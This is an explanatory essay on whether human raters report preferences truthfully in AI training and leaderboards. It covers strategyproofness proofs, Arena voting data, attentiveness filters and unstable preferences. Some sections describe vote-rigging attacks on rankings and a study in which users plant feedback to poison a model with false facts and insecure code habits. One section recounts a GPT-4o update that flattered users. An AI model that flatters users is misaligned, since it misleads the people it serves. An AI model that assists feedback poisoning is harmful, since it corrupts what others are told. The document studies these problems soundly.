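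Kleine Buening and colleagues use this construction to prove that one liar can make the result almost arbitrarily bad. The proof requires that the liar can report a preference as strong as those of the other ten combined. If each of the ten valued feature 1 at 1 per unit, A's total would be about 100, and a lie of the same size would fail. One rater is dangerous mainly when the others care little, or when nothing limits how strong a preference that rater can claim.

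### What a strategyproof method must give up

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that no strategyproof method, meaning one that gives raters no reason to lie, can guarantee finding the best model for the group. With *k* raters, any such method achieves at most 1/*k* of the best possible total utility in the worst case, however many labels it has.

The proof turns any training method into a voting rule. It uses one prompt with several possible outputs and gives each output its own feature, so that raters can rank the outputs in any order. Each rater values her favourite at 1, her second choice at just under 1, and everything else at almost nothing. If the training method is strategyproof, so is the voting rule it produces. By the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, the rule must then either follow one fixed rater or have at most two possible winners.

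Both possibilities can produce far less total value for the raters than was available. Suppose the method follows one of ten raters, whose favourite output is worth almost nothing to the other nine, and those nine all highly value a different output. The total is then about 1, when about 10 was available. If the method can choose only between two fixed outputs, every rater may strongly prefer other outputs, and the total is then close to zero.

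Choosing by lottery doesn't help. Gibbard extended his theorem to rules that use chance and found that a strategyproof one must be a random mixture of dictatorships and rules confined to two options. Suppose ten raters each have a different favourite, worth 1 to that rater and almost nothing to the others, but all ten value the same second choice at 0.99. The second choice is worth 9.9 in total, while a lottery that picks one rater's favourite is worth about 1.

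The bound describes the worst case, and raters who broadly agree would lose much less. But it rules out any general method that is both strategyproof and close to optimal, so anyone proposing a method with both properties has to assume more about the raters or the outputs.

### Taking the median rater

The method that Kleine Buening and colleagues propose replaces the average of the raters' weights with the median. It has four steps:

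1. Fit a separate set of weights to each rater's labels.
2. Around each set, mark out a range of weights that the labels can't rule out.
3. For each feature, take the median across raters, allowing for every combination of weights within those ranges.
4. Choose the model whose utility is highest under the least favourable of these medians.

The last step is a standard precaution against trusting a poor estimate, and the median addresses the incentive to misreport. If five raters put weights of −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3 on warmth, the median is 1. If the last rater claims a weight of 300 instead, the median stays at 1, but the average rises from 0.6 to 60. In the eleven-rater example, ten raters put no weight on feature 3, so the median is zero whatever the lying rater reports.

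The guarantee requires that a developer can raise or lower the average level of each feature without affecting the others. The best model for any set of weights then has as much as possible of every feature with a positive weight and as little as possible of every feature with a negative weight. Only the sign of each median weight matters, so the method reduces the choice among many models to a separate majority vote on each feature, between more and less of it.

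Outputs often don't allow this, since a more detailed answer is usually longer. When features trade off, raters can manipulate even the median. Here are the balanced and detailed outputs again, with three raters:

| | Weight on detail | Weight on warmth | Balanced output | Detailed output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Rater 2 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Rater 3 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
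| Median weights | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.53 |

With honest reports, the balanced output scores highest under the median weights, and two of the three raters prefer it. If Rater 1 claims not to care about warmth, the median weight on warmth drops to 0.15 and the balanced output's value falls to 0.43. Rater 1 then gets the detailed output, which she prefers.

Even when features are independent, the method is only approximately strategyproof, because it has to estimate weights from noisy labels. A weight near zero may come out with the wrong sign, and a rater can guard against this by labelling as if the weight were larger. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − *δ*, the gain from any misreport is no more than a constant times

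$$\kappa_i \sqrt{\frac{d + \ln(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

where *d* is the number of features and *κ* measures how poorly the rater's assigned pairs cover the features of the models that training could produce. Four times as many labels per rater halve this limit. A real reward model has a very large *d*, so for a product user who answers three comparisons a year the formula promises nothing.

The gap between the method's total utility and the best possible is also bounded. One part of the bound shrinks roughly as √(*d*/*k*) as the number of raters, *k*, grows. The other part increases with *k*, as *k*√(*d*/*n*), where *n* is the number of labels from each rater. Quadrupling the raters therefore halves the first part, but keeping the second from growing takes 16 times as many labels from each rater, or 64 times as many overall.

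The proof that the first part shrinks relies on the median approaching the average as more raters join. This is true if the raters' weights spread evenly around their average, but in a lopsided group the two can stay apart however many raters join. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe such a group in a different context, where a company trains a chatbot for college applicants on its customers' feedback. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college.

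Suppose that out of 100 users, 80 lose 1 unit each from seeing the information and 20, the students who need the grant, gain 10 units each. The average weight is +1.2, so showing the information is better for the group. But the median is −1, so the chatbot leaves it out. Using the median protects against exaggeration because it doesn't count how strongly people feel, but this also means the students' larger gains get no extra weight.

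### Answering as if preferences were stronger

Wojtowicz and colleagues found a kind of misreport that benefits a rater whatever the other raters do. They assume that the developer pools all labels, that the fit has converged, and that deployed pairs resemble training pairs. Under these assumptions, the trained model gives each rater the same average utility as a lottery that draws one rater at random for each deployed pair and uses that rater's label.

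Suppose a rater prefers one output to another by 0.85 units. Under the Bradley-Terry model, she picks it 70% of the time. If she labels as though her preference were three times as strong, she picks it 93% of the time. If she supplies 1% of the labels, this exaggeration raises the trained model's chance of giving her preferred output by 0.23 percentage points, which is worth about 0.002 units to her each time the model chooses between the two outputs. Her gain is proportional to her share of the labels and doesn't depend on how anyone else labels. The more she exaggerates, the more she gains, until she picks her preferred output every time.

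A rater who always picks the output she prefers has told the truth on every pair, so it is odd to call this lying. She misreports only in that the developer takes her consistency as a sign of strong preferences. A rater who paid more attention would produce the same labels, and Kleine Buening and colleagues wrote their definition to avoid judging such cases. The incentive to choose consistently improves the data if the developer only wants to know which output people prefer. It does harm when the developer uses choice rates to weigh a mild preference against a strong one, because consistent raters then count for more than hesitant ones who care just as much.

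### Voting on each query

The lottery also explains why pooled training becomes strategyproof once raters stop choosing at random. Each label then moves the model towards one side of one pair, as a vote does. Wojtowicz and colleagues generalise this into a family of methods that decide each deployed query by a separate vote, using only the direction of each preference. The vote can follow majority rule or any other weakly monotonic rule.

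These methods are strategyproof because a vote on one query has no effect on any other, as in the series of tree-planting votes designed by Vossler and colleagues. The 1/*k* bound doesn't apply to them because the model only ever chooses between two outputs. The argument doesn't extend to a language model answering a new prompt, because the model then has far more than two possible outputs.

Random dictatorship, which answers each query as one randomly drawn rater would, also belongs to the family. The developer must fix each rater's chance of selection beforehand so that no label can change it. A single ordinary model can match this lottery's average utility for every rater, either exactly or as closely as the developer likes, so the developer doesn't need to run the lottery.

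Random dictatorship can do arbitrarily badly. With the 100 college applicants, showing the grant information is worth 120 units in total (200 for the 20 who need it, minus 80 for the others). A lottery among the users would show it 20% of the time, for an expected 24 units, while a coin toss would give an expected 60. Wojtowicz and colleagues identify the dangerous pattern as one where a few people feel strongly and nearly everyone else leans mildly the other way.

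The researchers looked for the worst case for random dictatorship in four sets of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and answers from language models. The last set had 2,387 annotators. In each, random dictatorship lost only a limited part of the best possible utility. This is some evidence that the worst case is rare, but the researchers estimated the strength of people's preferences from choices alone, which can't separate a weak preference from a careless rater. They also reduced the language model answers to 15 features, which could hide a strong minority concern that those features don't capture.

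### What raters and developers would have to know

All the results on whole training methods assume that utility is a weighted sum of fixed, known features. The weighted sum can still describe complicated tastes if the list of features is long enough. Keeping the features fixed is harder, because training a reward model usually changes them. Wojtowicz and colleagues say that their guarantees are only approximate in that case, and they leave the size of the error to future research.

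The median method also requires knowing who supplied each label, and so does random dictatorship if the developer fits a model to each person. Data companies can record this for paid annotators. A public site that doesn't require a login can't reliably do so, and one person with ten accounts would count as ten raters. Pooled training doesn't require this information, but it also doesn't control each rater's share of the labels, so a person can gain influence by labelling more.

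The knowledge a rater needs depends on the misreport. To gain from the false label for C over B, she has to know that B is the main rival. Suppose B and C swap places in the rankings of the other five raters. Honest labels then give 8 wins to A, her favourite, and 7 to C, the output she likes least, so the false label for C creates a tie between them. The lie now loses her 5 units, whereas it gained her 3 in the original case. If she can't tell which case she is in, she should lie only if she thinks B is more than 62.5% likely to be the rival. She would also need to know that the developer optimises hard and that no other pairs in the data will change the ranking.

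Few raters know how others have labeled outputs or what else the model might have said, because developers don't publish labels while they collect them and a rater usually sees only two outputs. Exaggeration requires neither piece of information, so it is the most plausible of these misreports, although it is also the least harmful.

### One rater among thousands

One objection to all these results is that a single rater in a large pool has almost nothing to gain by misreporting, so hardly anyone would plan to do it. The formula for exaggeration supports this. If 10,000 people supply equal shares of the labels, the rater with a preference of 0.85 units gains about 0.00002 units per query by exaggerating threefold.

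But the same arithmetic weakens the incentive to label honestly, since tossing a coin would also leave that rater only about 0.00002 units worse off. A defender of pairwise labels therefore can't dismiss the lies because the stakes are small and still rely on those stakes to keep raters honest. Carson and colleagues could set aside the size of the incentive because, for a single binary choice, it always favoured telling the truth.

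The pool of raters isn't always large. When five people label a whole dataset, as in Whitfill and Slocum's study, each has a 20% share and gains 2,000 times as much from exaggerating as a rater in a pool of 10,000. Even in a big dataset, only a handful of people may have labelled prompts about a particular local election or a rare disease. One rater's share of the labels on that topic could be large, depending on how much the reward model learns about it from other prompts.

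Raters can also act together. If 500 members of a campaign exaggerate in a pool of 10,000, their effect on the model is 500 times that of one person, and each member benefits from the whole effect. Strategyproofness does not rule this out, because its definition considers only one rater changing labels at a time. Suppose three raters decide two proposals by majority vote. One rater would gain 10 units if the first proposal passed, another would gain 10 if the second passed, and each of them would lose 1 from the other's proposal. The third rater opposes both. If everyone votes honestly, both proposals fail, but if the first two raters agree to support each other's proposals, both pass and each of them gains 9. No rater could have gained by lying alone. Some researchers add payments to training methods to reward truthful labels, but these face the same difficulty if a group cares more about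 the model than about the money.

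## How unpaid users and volunteers choose

Most of the lies the theory describes benefit only a rater who wants the trained model to behave in a certain way. A person who picks between two answers in the middle of a conversation is usually there for another reason. Companies rarely publish their users' choices, so the largest public record of how unpaid people choose comes from Arena, which has released well over a million votes.

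### What an unpaid rater wants from a click

Users in a hurry want to dismiss the comparison, and the quickest way is to press either button without reading the second answer.

If a product always continues the conversation from the answer a user picks, users who care about the task have an immediate reason to pick the one they prefer. This reason doesn't depend on other raters or on whether anyone trains on the label. But it only encourages users to report truthfully which answer is more useful to them in that conversation. For example, a programmer with a deadline in an hour would choose working code over a clearer explanation of the bug, even if the explanation would serve most people better. The incentive disappears if both answers stay on the screen, because users can then copy one and click the other.

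Some users hope to improve later models, which is the motive closest to a referendum voter's. A few want to promote a particular model or opinion, and they may be willing to submit hundreds of labels to do so.

Curiosity also motivates people to vote on Arena, because the site reveals the models' names only afterward. It doesn't motivate them to vote carefully, since every button reveals the names. Volunteers also don't always need the answer to the question they submit. *RSI Arena* (2026) describes a similar site that ran for four days, both at a language model conference and online. Visitors could draw a ready-made question from a bank instead of writing their own.

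The records show that people take part unevenly, but not who had which motive. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed about 1.8 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. The votes came from roughly 492,000 identifiers, which Arena derives from network addresses, an average of fewer than four votes each. The most active 1% of identifiers cast 22% of the votes on models that never changed. A small group with unusual motives could therefore supply a large part of the data.

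### Ties, "both are bad" and forced choices

Arena's voters can choose the left answer, the right answer, a tie, or "both are bad". In the records that Chen and colleagues studied, 18.7% of votes were ties and 17.0% were "both are bad", so voters didn't pick a winner in more than a third of votes. At the conference site, 12% of the votes that passed its quality checks were ties and 10% were "both are bad".

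An interface with only two buttons makes all these people pick a side. Suppose 64 out of 100 voters have a clear preference and 70% of them favour the first answer. If the other 36 toss a coin, the first answer's share falls to about 63% and the score gap falls from 0.85 to 0.52. This is a fair summary for the voters who see a tie, because they are indifferent. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Arena's calculation treats a tie as one win for each model, which has the same average effect as a coin toss. But a forced choice adds noise, and if a pair's only label comes from a coin toss, the developer records a definite win that the voter didn't mean.

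Chen and colleagues model a voter who presses "Both are bad" when even the better answer falls short of a minimum standard. Such a voter may still prefer one of the two answers. A forced choice would reveal that preference but hide the more important fact that neither answer was acceptable. The user who complained on OpenAI's forum about choosing between two wrong answers was in this position. The Bradley-Terry model cannot represent that both answers are unacceptable, because it uses only the difference between their scores.

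More buttons also give a partisan voter more ways to misreport. If she thinks her favourite model wrote the worse answer, she can deny the rival a win by pressing "tie" or closing the page, without having to vote for the worse answer.

Voters' standard for choosing "both are bad" also changes over time. Chen and colleagues looked at 1.26 million votes on pairs of models whose versions were fixed, so any change had to come from the voters, their prompts or the site. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose in all 14 pairs with enough votes in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Votes from the same identifiers became harsher over time, and newcomers in 2024 were harsher on their first vote than newcomers in 2023. The likely reason is that people had got used to better models.

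Harder questions could produce the same pattern. The public log contains no prompt text, but it records language, length and difficulty tags. Controlling for the prompt and the conversation lowered the monthly rise only from 1.71 to 1.57 points, and the rise was still 1.30 points for easy English prompts with a single question. An unrecorded change in the prompts could explain part of the rise, but it would have to be much larger than the recorded changes.

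Choices between the two answers were steadier than "both are bad" votes. When voters named a winner, they chose the higher-ranked model about two thirds of the time, and this share showed no trend in 2024, with a margin of error of 1.9 points over the period. Over the same months, the share of "both are bad" votes on a given pair rose by about 14 points. Pairwise labels from January and August 2024 therefore mean roughly the same thing, but judgments of whether an answer is good enough are not comparable in this way. This favours comparisons over thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which record such judgments.

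The steady share also suggests that voters did not become more careless, because careless voting would have pulled it towards 50%. But the comparisons with a named winner may have changed as more voters rejected both answers, and the steady share doesn't show how careful voters were to begin with.

### Measuring attentiveness

Cai and Li propose a formula for the missing quantity, which they call attentiveness. If *p* is the share of the whole population that would prefer the first answer, a user with attentiveness *η* picks it with probability

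$$P(\text{picks } y_1) = \frac{1}{2} + \eta \left(p - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

At *η* = 1 the user chooses as a careful member of the population would, and at *η* = 0 the user tosses a coin. In between, the user judges carefully with probability *η* and tosses a coin otherwise. With attentiveness of 0.5, as in the earlier example where half the raters tossed a coin, a 70% preference becomes 60%. Stronger preferences shrink by more:

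| True share | True score gap | Share at attentiveness 0.5 | Score gap at attentiveness 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 55% | 0.20 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 60% | 0.41 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 70% | 0.85 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 74.5% | 1.07 |

At this level of attention, the share preferring either answer cannot exceed 75%, so the reward gap cannot exceed 1.10. The gap should be more than five times as large when 99% of careful people agree as when 70% do, but with half the attention it is less than three times as large. Inattention therefore shrinks the gap most when one answer is clearly better, as when correct medical advice is compared with dangerous advice.

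A developer can't undo this without knowing *η*, which can't be estimated from the labels alone. Cai and Li give the example of a user who picks the first answer 60% of the time. The user may be fully attentive with a true rate of 60%, or have attentiveness of 0.2 with a true rate of 100%. Both give the same probability for every label, so collecting more labels doesn't help. Arena's two thirds could likewise come from fully attentive voters with a true rate of 67%, or from voters with attentiveness of 0.5 and a true rate of 83%.

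The problem is worst in the standard setup, where both answers come from the same model. Neither position is better on average, so the true rate is 50% and the formula gives 50% however attentive the user is. Cai and Li therefore generate the two answers with different models, one better than the other. They suggest that engineers or language experts first label a few dozen such pairs to find out how often the better model's answer should be preferred. A user who picks that model's answers much less often is probably not paying attention.

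Their procedure uses the expectation-maximisation algorithm, a standard method for estimating quantities that nobody can observe directly:

1. Start with a guess about the users, for example that 80% have attentiveness of 0.98 and the rest 0.2.
2. For each user, work out how likely their record of choices would be at each level, and combine this with the guess to get the probability that they are attentive.
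3. Use these probabilities to improve the guess, and repeat the second step until the estimates settle.
4. Discard the labels of the users who seem least attentive, and train on the remainder.

Suppose the better model should win 74% of the time. An attentive user then picks it 73.5% of the time, and a casual user 54.8%. Under the starting guess for the share of casual users, a user who picks it 27 times out of 50 has a 95% probability of being casual. If she picks it 33 times, the probability is 12%.

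Much shorter records are weak evidence of whether a user is casual. A user who picks the better model in two out of three comparisons has a 19% probability of being casual, close to the 20% assumed at the start. Even picking the weaker model all three times raises the probability only to 55%. The average Arena identifier supplied fewer than four votes, so the method could classify only the most active volunteers with any confidence. It can still estimate how attentive users are as a group, because that estimate pools everyone's records.

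### What the simulated users can show

Cai and Li ran their tests on 400 simulated users, with about 50 comparisons each. They used the Skywork reward model to make the careful choices and generated the careless ones at random. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model by DPO, with and without the data from the least attentive fifth of users.

| Prompts and mix of users | Win rate, all users | Win rate after filtering |
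|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, two types of user | 63% | 67% |
| UltraFeedback, attentiveness spread out | 58% | 64% |
| HelpSteer3, two types of user | 67% | 73% |
| HelpSteer3, attentiveness spread out | 67% | 68% |

The win rate is measured against the same model before training. Filtering helped in all four cases, although it left less data. When both answers came from the same model, the win rate was 59% with or without filtering. Discarding users by their true attentiveness, which is possible only in a simulation, raised it to 67%. This supports the idea that the developer needs two unequal models to identify attentive users.

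The tests favour the method in two ways. The careless users chose between the two options at random with equal probability, as the formula assumes. The reward model that supplied the careful labels was also used to pick the winners, so a trained model did well by matching that reward model's preferences. Scores on two benchmarks of knowledge and arithmetic also improved, but usually by only a point or two. The results show that the procedure works when users behave as the formula describes, but not whether real users behave that way.

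Honest disagreement is a more serious problem. Suppose a user reads everything carefully but likes the weaker model's terse style and picks its answers half the time. Her choices look like coin tosses, so the filter discards her. The formula measures attention by agreement with the population, so an unusual taste counts as carelessness. For this reason, Coyne objected to scoring raters by their agreement with one another when the labels are meant to record what people prefer.

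Cai and Li allow for groups of users with different win rates, such as doctoral students in mathematics, chemistry and biology. This helps when the groups ask about different subjects, but not when two people ask the same question and want different answers.

They also acknowledge that attentiveness may vary between comparisons. The same person may read two short answers closely and skim two long ones. The filter would then have to evaluate individual labels instead of users, with even less evidence for each decision.

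### A coin toss or a lean

The formula assumes that inattentive people choose at random. If they go by something they can see at a glance, it needs another term. Let *q* be the share of inattentive choices that go to the first answer:

$$P(\text{picks } y_1) = \eta\, p + (1 - \eta)\, q$$

Suppose 70% of careful readers prefer a short, accurate answer to a long, vague one, but people who skim pick the long one 80% of the time. If half of all choices are made carefully, the short answer's share is 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 20% = 45%, and the reward model would learn that the vague answer is better. If the skimmers tossed a coin instead, the short answer would still win, with 60%. Coin tosses can shrink a preference but never reverse it, so the harm from inattention depends heavily on which kind is more common.

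If hurried users click on the left answer, a site can neutralise this bias by randomly choosing which answer goes there. Each answer then benefits equally often, and the clicks are equivalent to coin tosses. This method doesn't work for biases towards length or flattery, because those are properties of the answer itself.

A bias toward a feature such as length would also mislead the filter. Suppose the better model writes the longer answer in 80% of pairs, and careful readers pick that model less often than that. A user who always clicks on the longer answer would pick the better model 80% of the time, so the procedure would rate this user as highly attentive and might discard careful users.

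There is little direct evidence on how volunteers choose. Min and colleagues mention that Arena publishes a version of its ranking that removes the effect of answer length, so its operators evidently expect length to influence votes. But the correction can't show whether voters favor longer answers because they skim or because they actually want more detail.

The conference site included an off-topic answer in 102 comparisons, and voters rejected it in 100 of them. If everyone who pays attention rejects an off-topic answer, this implies attentiveness of about 0.96. But noticing an off-topic answer takes a few seconds, and a voter who skims for length and headings would usually notice it too. *RSI Arena* also counted a vote only if the voter had enough time to read both answers, and removed other votes as noise. It kept 1,291 of 1,685 ordinary votes, discarding 23%.

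Together, these figures suggest that few visitors clicked blindly, though more may have chosen without reading everything. Visitors to a research conference are probably more careful than most people, so the results are weak evidence of how users of a popular product behave.

A site that records voting times could investigate whether inattentive voters choose at random or lean towards certain answers by comparing quick and slow votes on the same kinds of pairs. An even split among quick votes would suggest random choice, whereas a lean would be more likely if quick votes favoured the longer or more flattering answer more than slow votes did. People who vote quickly may also have different tastes, so it would be best to compare quick and slow votes from the same person.

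### Volunteers with a stake in the ranking

A high place on a public ranking brings a model publicity, users and investment. Someone who admires the model or works for the company behind it therefore has a reason to vote for it that has little to do with the two answers being compared. Arena hides the models' names to prevent this, but researchers have repeatedly found that a determined visitor can often work out which model wrote an answer.

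*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimates, using a simulated copy of the ranking, that moving one of the top five models to another place among them would take between about 160 and 3,800 dishonest votes. The model a dishonest voter favours seldom appears, so casting that many votes would mean submitting between 10,000 and 237,000 prompts. At one prompt a minute, even 10,000 would take more than 160 hours. A single fan is unlikely to do this by hand, and an attacker would need software or a lot of help.

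An attacker can save effort by also voting on comparisons in which the favourite doesn't appear. The false label for C over B in the six-rater example is such a vote. In simulations with about 1.7 million real votes, Min and colleagues found that a few hundred such votes could improve a model's rank. In the case most favourable to the attacker, who knew every model's identity, 20,000 dishonest votes raised the chosen models by about ten places on average, compared with four places when the attacker voted only on comparisons that included the favourite. In a more realistic simulation with 25 models, the average gain was three to five places.

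When Min and colleagues added 100,000 genuine votes by other people, the attacker lost only about one place. Discarding votes that contradicted a model's past record reduced the attacker's gain to six or seven places, but this rule also throws out the vote of anyone who sincerely prefers an answer by the weaker model.

Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, repeated the exercise on a public set of more than 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models. Dishonest votes equal to less than 2% of the total were enough to raise many models by two or three places. With votes equal to 10%, some models rose by 15 to 20 places, although models just below the top were harder to move. They trace the weakness to the Borda count and conclude that it affects any ranking that fits a Bradley-Terry model to open votes, even if its operators are impartial.

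Arena's developers cooperated with the researchers behind the 2025 work, who had informed them in August 2024. The site already had bot protection, limits on how often a person can vote, and a system for detecting suspicious users, and it was adding a login and a test to confirm that voters are human. In a note printed with *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, the developers said they were not aware of any attempt to manipulate the ranking. They have also disputed a separate 2025 criticism by Singh and others that their testing and sampling practices favour some companies.

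All of these attacks were simulated on copies of old data, so they show that such attacks are possible but not whether volunteers carry them out. The developers' statement is some evidence that such attacks are rare, but it dates from January 2025, and Min and colleagues' detection tests missed many of their simulated attackers.

False labels also threaten a ranking more than a reward model. Two neighbouring models in a ranking may differ by only a few points, so a small number of false labels can change their order. In reward model training, if 2% of the labels on a pair with a 70% preference are reversed at random, the preference falls to 69.2% and the score gap from 0.85 to 0.81, which would hardly affect training. A reward model is more vulnerable when the false labels are concentrated on one subject.

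### When the rater also writes the question

Volunteers and product users write the prompts as well as choosing between the responses, unlike voters in a referendum, who only answer a question the authorities drafted. This gives them influence that the theory of a single binary choice doesn't cover.

One method in *Leaderboard Hacking* uses only honest votes. A supporter asks questions in a language or on a subject where their favourite model does unusually well, then votes for the better answer. The model wins more often than it would on an ordinary mixture of questions. Fleisig and colleagues tested this by adding copies of real votes in a favourable language, and found gains similar in size to those from false votes. Strategyproofness doesn't prevent this, because every label is truthful and only the choice of questions is strategic.

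Product users can go further, since they can steer both the topic and the content of the model's responses. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studies a user with no special access who gets the model to produce a false claim some of the time and gives positive feedback whenever it does. If the developer trains on that feedback, the model becomes more likely to make the claim, even in unrelated conversations. The paper reports that a few hundred interactions were enough to teach a model facts about an imaginary animal, false financial news and insecure programming habits.

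The researchers tested this on two open models with 7 billion parameters. In the experiment with imaginary things, the training data had 2,000 examples, 200 of them planted, and a public dataset stood in for the ratings of ordinary users. The method worked both with ratings of single answers and with pairwise labels. To estimate an upper limit on the effect, the researchers also wrote false examples directly into the training data, which a real user couldn't do. The model then chose the false statement in 97% of multiple-choice questions, but its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a developer who looked only at such tests would not notice the damage.

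A popular product collects far more feedback, so 200 planted ratings would be a tiny fraction of it rather than a tenth, but Hillel and colleagues cite evidence that the number of harmful examples matters more than their share. The subject probably matters too. An attacker who rates answers about an invented animal faces no honest ratings that would counteract theirs, whereas thousands of people may rate answers about pasta. The experiments used small models and assumed a developer who trains on user feedback without filtering it. They don't show that anyone has altered a commercial product this way.

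Whether planted feedback is a lie depends on the question. A campaigner who wants the model to repeat a false story can answer "What should the model say?" truthfully, because she is reporting the outcome she prefers. A procedure that makes it optimal for people to report their wishes therefore does not stop people whose wishes are harmful. A developer has to use other means, such as checking facts or limiting how much one account can contribute.

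### The flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI has described a case in which feedback from ordinary users helped make a model worse. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

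In its longer account, OpenAI says that the new signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together with the other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It adds that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, says the company "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Besides adding the ratings, the update changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish a version of the model trained without the ratings. The episode is therefore good evidence that user feedback can push a model towards flattery, but we can infer little from it about how much the ratings contributed.

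These users had nothing obvious to gain from misreporting. Before the release, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, their choices in side-by-side comparisons and how they used the product. The combined results suggested that they liked it. Usage isn't self-reported, so if all three measures agreed, the simplest explanation is that people enjoyed the answers and said so. But OpenAI doesn't give separate results for each measure, and part of the ratings could come from careless clicks that lean towards praise.

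Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company overruled them because users responded positively. The testers knew the company's written rules for the model, which discourage flattery, and were checking whether it behaved as intended, while users were reporting whether they liked an answer. Because the two groups judged by different standards, both could be truthful and still disagree, as in the rent control example.

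A user's truthful preference can depend on when she gives it, as well as on the standard she uses. Suppose a user asks about a plan to leave her job and start a business. When she reads the responses, praise is worth 3 to her and criticism is worth 1, so she truthfully prefers the praise. Over the following year, acting on the praise would leave her 5 worse off, while the criticism would leave her 4 better off. In total, the praise is worth −2 to her and the criticism 5, so a year later she would truthfully prefer the criticism.

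Like pairwise labels, ratings also affect answers to other prompts. A user who enjoys one compliment may not want a system that compliments everybody.

Rewarding users for truthful ratings would not have prevented this, because it would have produced more reports of the same short-term liking. OpenAI said it would instead give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, test specifically for flattery, and let doubts about a model's behaviour block a release even when users' ratings are good. Long-term satisfaction is closer to what users have reason to care about, but it is harder to turn into labels. A user who is pleased with ChatGPT after three months has read hundreds of answers, and her satisfaction doesn't show which of them contributed to it.

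## Whether labels report a stable preference at all

Incentive compatibility gives people a reason to report the preference they hold, and the theory assumes that they already value one outcome above the other. A rater who must choose between two polite replies to "Hello" may have no preference to report, unlike the users who enjoyed the flattering version of GPT-4o.

Carson, Groves and Machina write in their EPA workshop paper that analysts who take an answer at face value assume the respondent told the truth and answered the question the researcher meant to ask. Incentives help only with truth-telling. Neither assumption covers a respondent who had no answer until asked. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that raters are often in this situation, and that developers should find out how often before they worry about how to combine labels.

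### Four kinds of response

Survey researchers have known about the problem since 1964, when Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times. On several issues, people's earlier answers barely predicted their later ones. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and the results change a lot when a survey adds a "don't know" option, which a labeling interface with only two buttons lacks.

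Psychologists found a related problem with people who do have a basis for choosing. In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic described people who chose one gamble over another but put a higher value on the one they had turned down. In other experiments, people chose differently when told of 90% survival than when told of 10% mortality, although the two mean the same thing. These people seem to work out a preference when asked, using whatever stands out at that moment. Psychologists call this a constructed preference.

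Ghafouri and colleagues sort raters' responses into four kinds:

| Response | What is behind it | What marks it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference; the rater answers because the task requires it | The answer changes when the same item comes back, and the content gives no basis for a preference |
| Constructed preference | A judgment made on the spot | The answer changes with the wording, although the meaning stays the same |
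| Measurement artifact | A fault in the task or in how the rater does it | The answer changes with the order of presentation, or an obvious failure gets a high score |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, which may still be forming | The answer stays the same across times, wordings and orders, and fits the rater's answers on related items |

In their notation, a rater's preference between two outputs can be 0, 1 or ∅ (none), but the stored label can only be 0 or 1. A single label therefore can't show whether the rater had a preference. For pairwise labels, the simplest test is to repeat some comparisons and count how often the rater picks the same output. A rater who chooses at random will pick the same output about half the time.

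### The same item, scored twice

Most preference datasets contain no repeated items, so Ghafouri and colleagues chose two that allow an approximate test of consistency. In PRISM, people talk to language models and score the answers. In PluriHarms, 100 people score how harmful prompts are, from 0 to 100. The researchers looked for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had judged, using software that estimates how close two texts are in meaning. They counted a pair as inconsistent if its scores differed by at least 15 points.

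By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent. The PRISM figure is uncertain. An appendix reports 54.9% for 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold, without explaining the difference. The model also gave the same answer in only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs, and a careful rater may well score different answers differently.

The researchers then examined 44 cases in which the prompt, answer and model were identical. The two scores differed by 35 points on average, and in one case by 90. They classified 25 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role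 model, which a reader could find either balanced or evasive. A third gave 47 and 1 to an answer that only repeated the prompt, so this person had probably not read it one of those times.

These are shares of the inconsistent cases, so we can't infer from them what share of all scores are non-attitudes. The classification also depends on the researchers' judgment of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about an exchange. All 18 greetings and similar pleasantries were classified as non-attitudes, partly because the method made that likely. PRISM's scores may also reflect the whole conversation, so a polite "You're welcome" could deserve a higher score after good advice than after bad advice.

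Ghafouri and colleagues are most concerned about value judgments, but all 25 non-attitudes involved small talk or plain facts. Only four of the 44 cases were about values, and the researchers classified three of those as constructed and one as genuine. The PRISM data therefore provide more evidence of unstable preferences about values than of missing ones, but little evidence of either.

### The same request in different words

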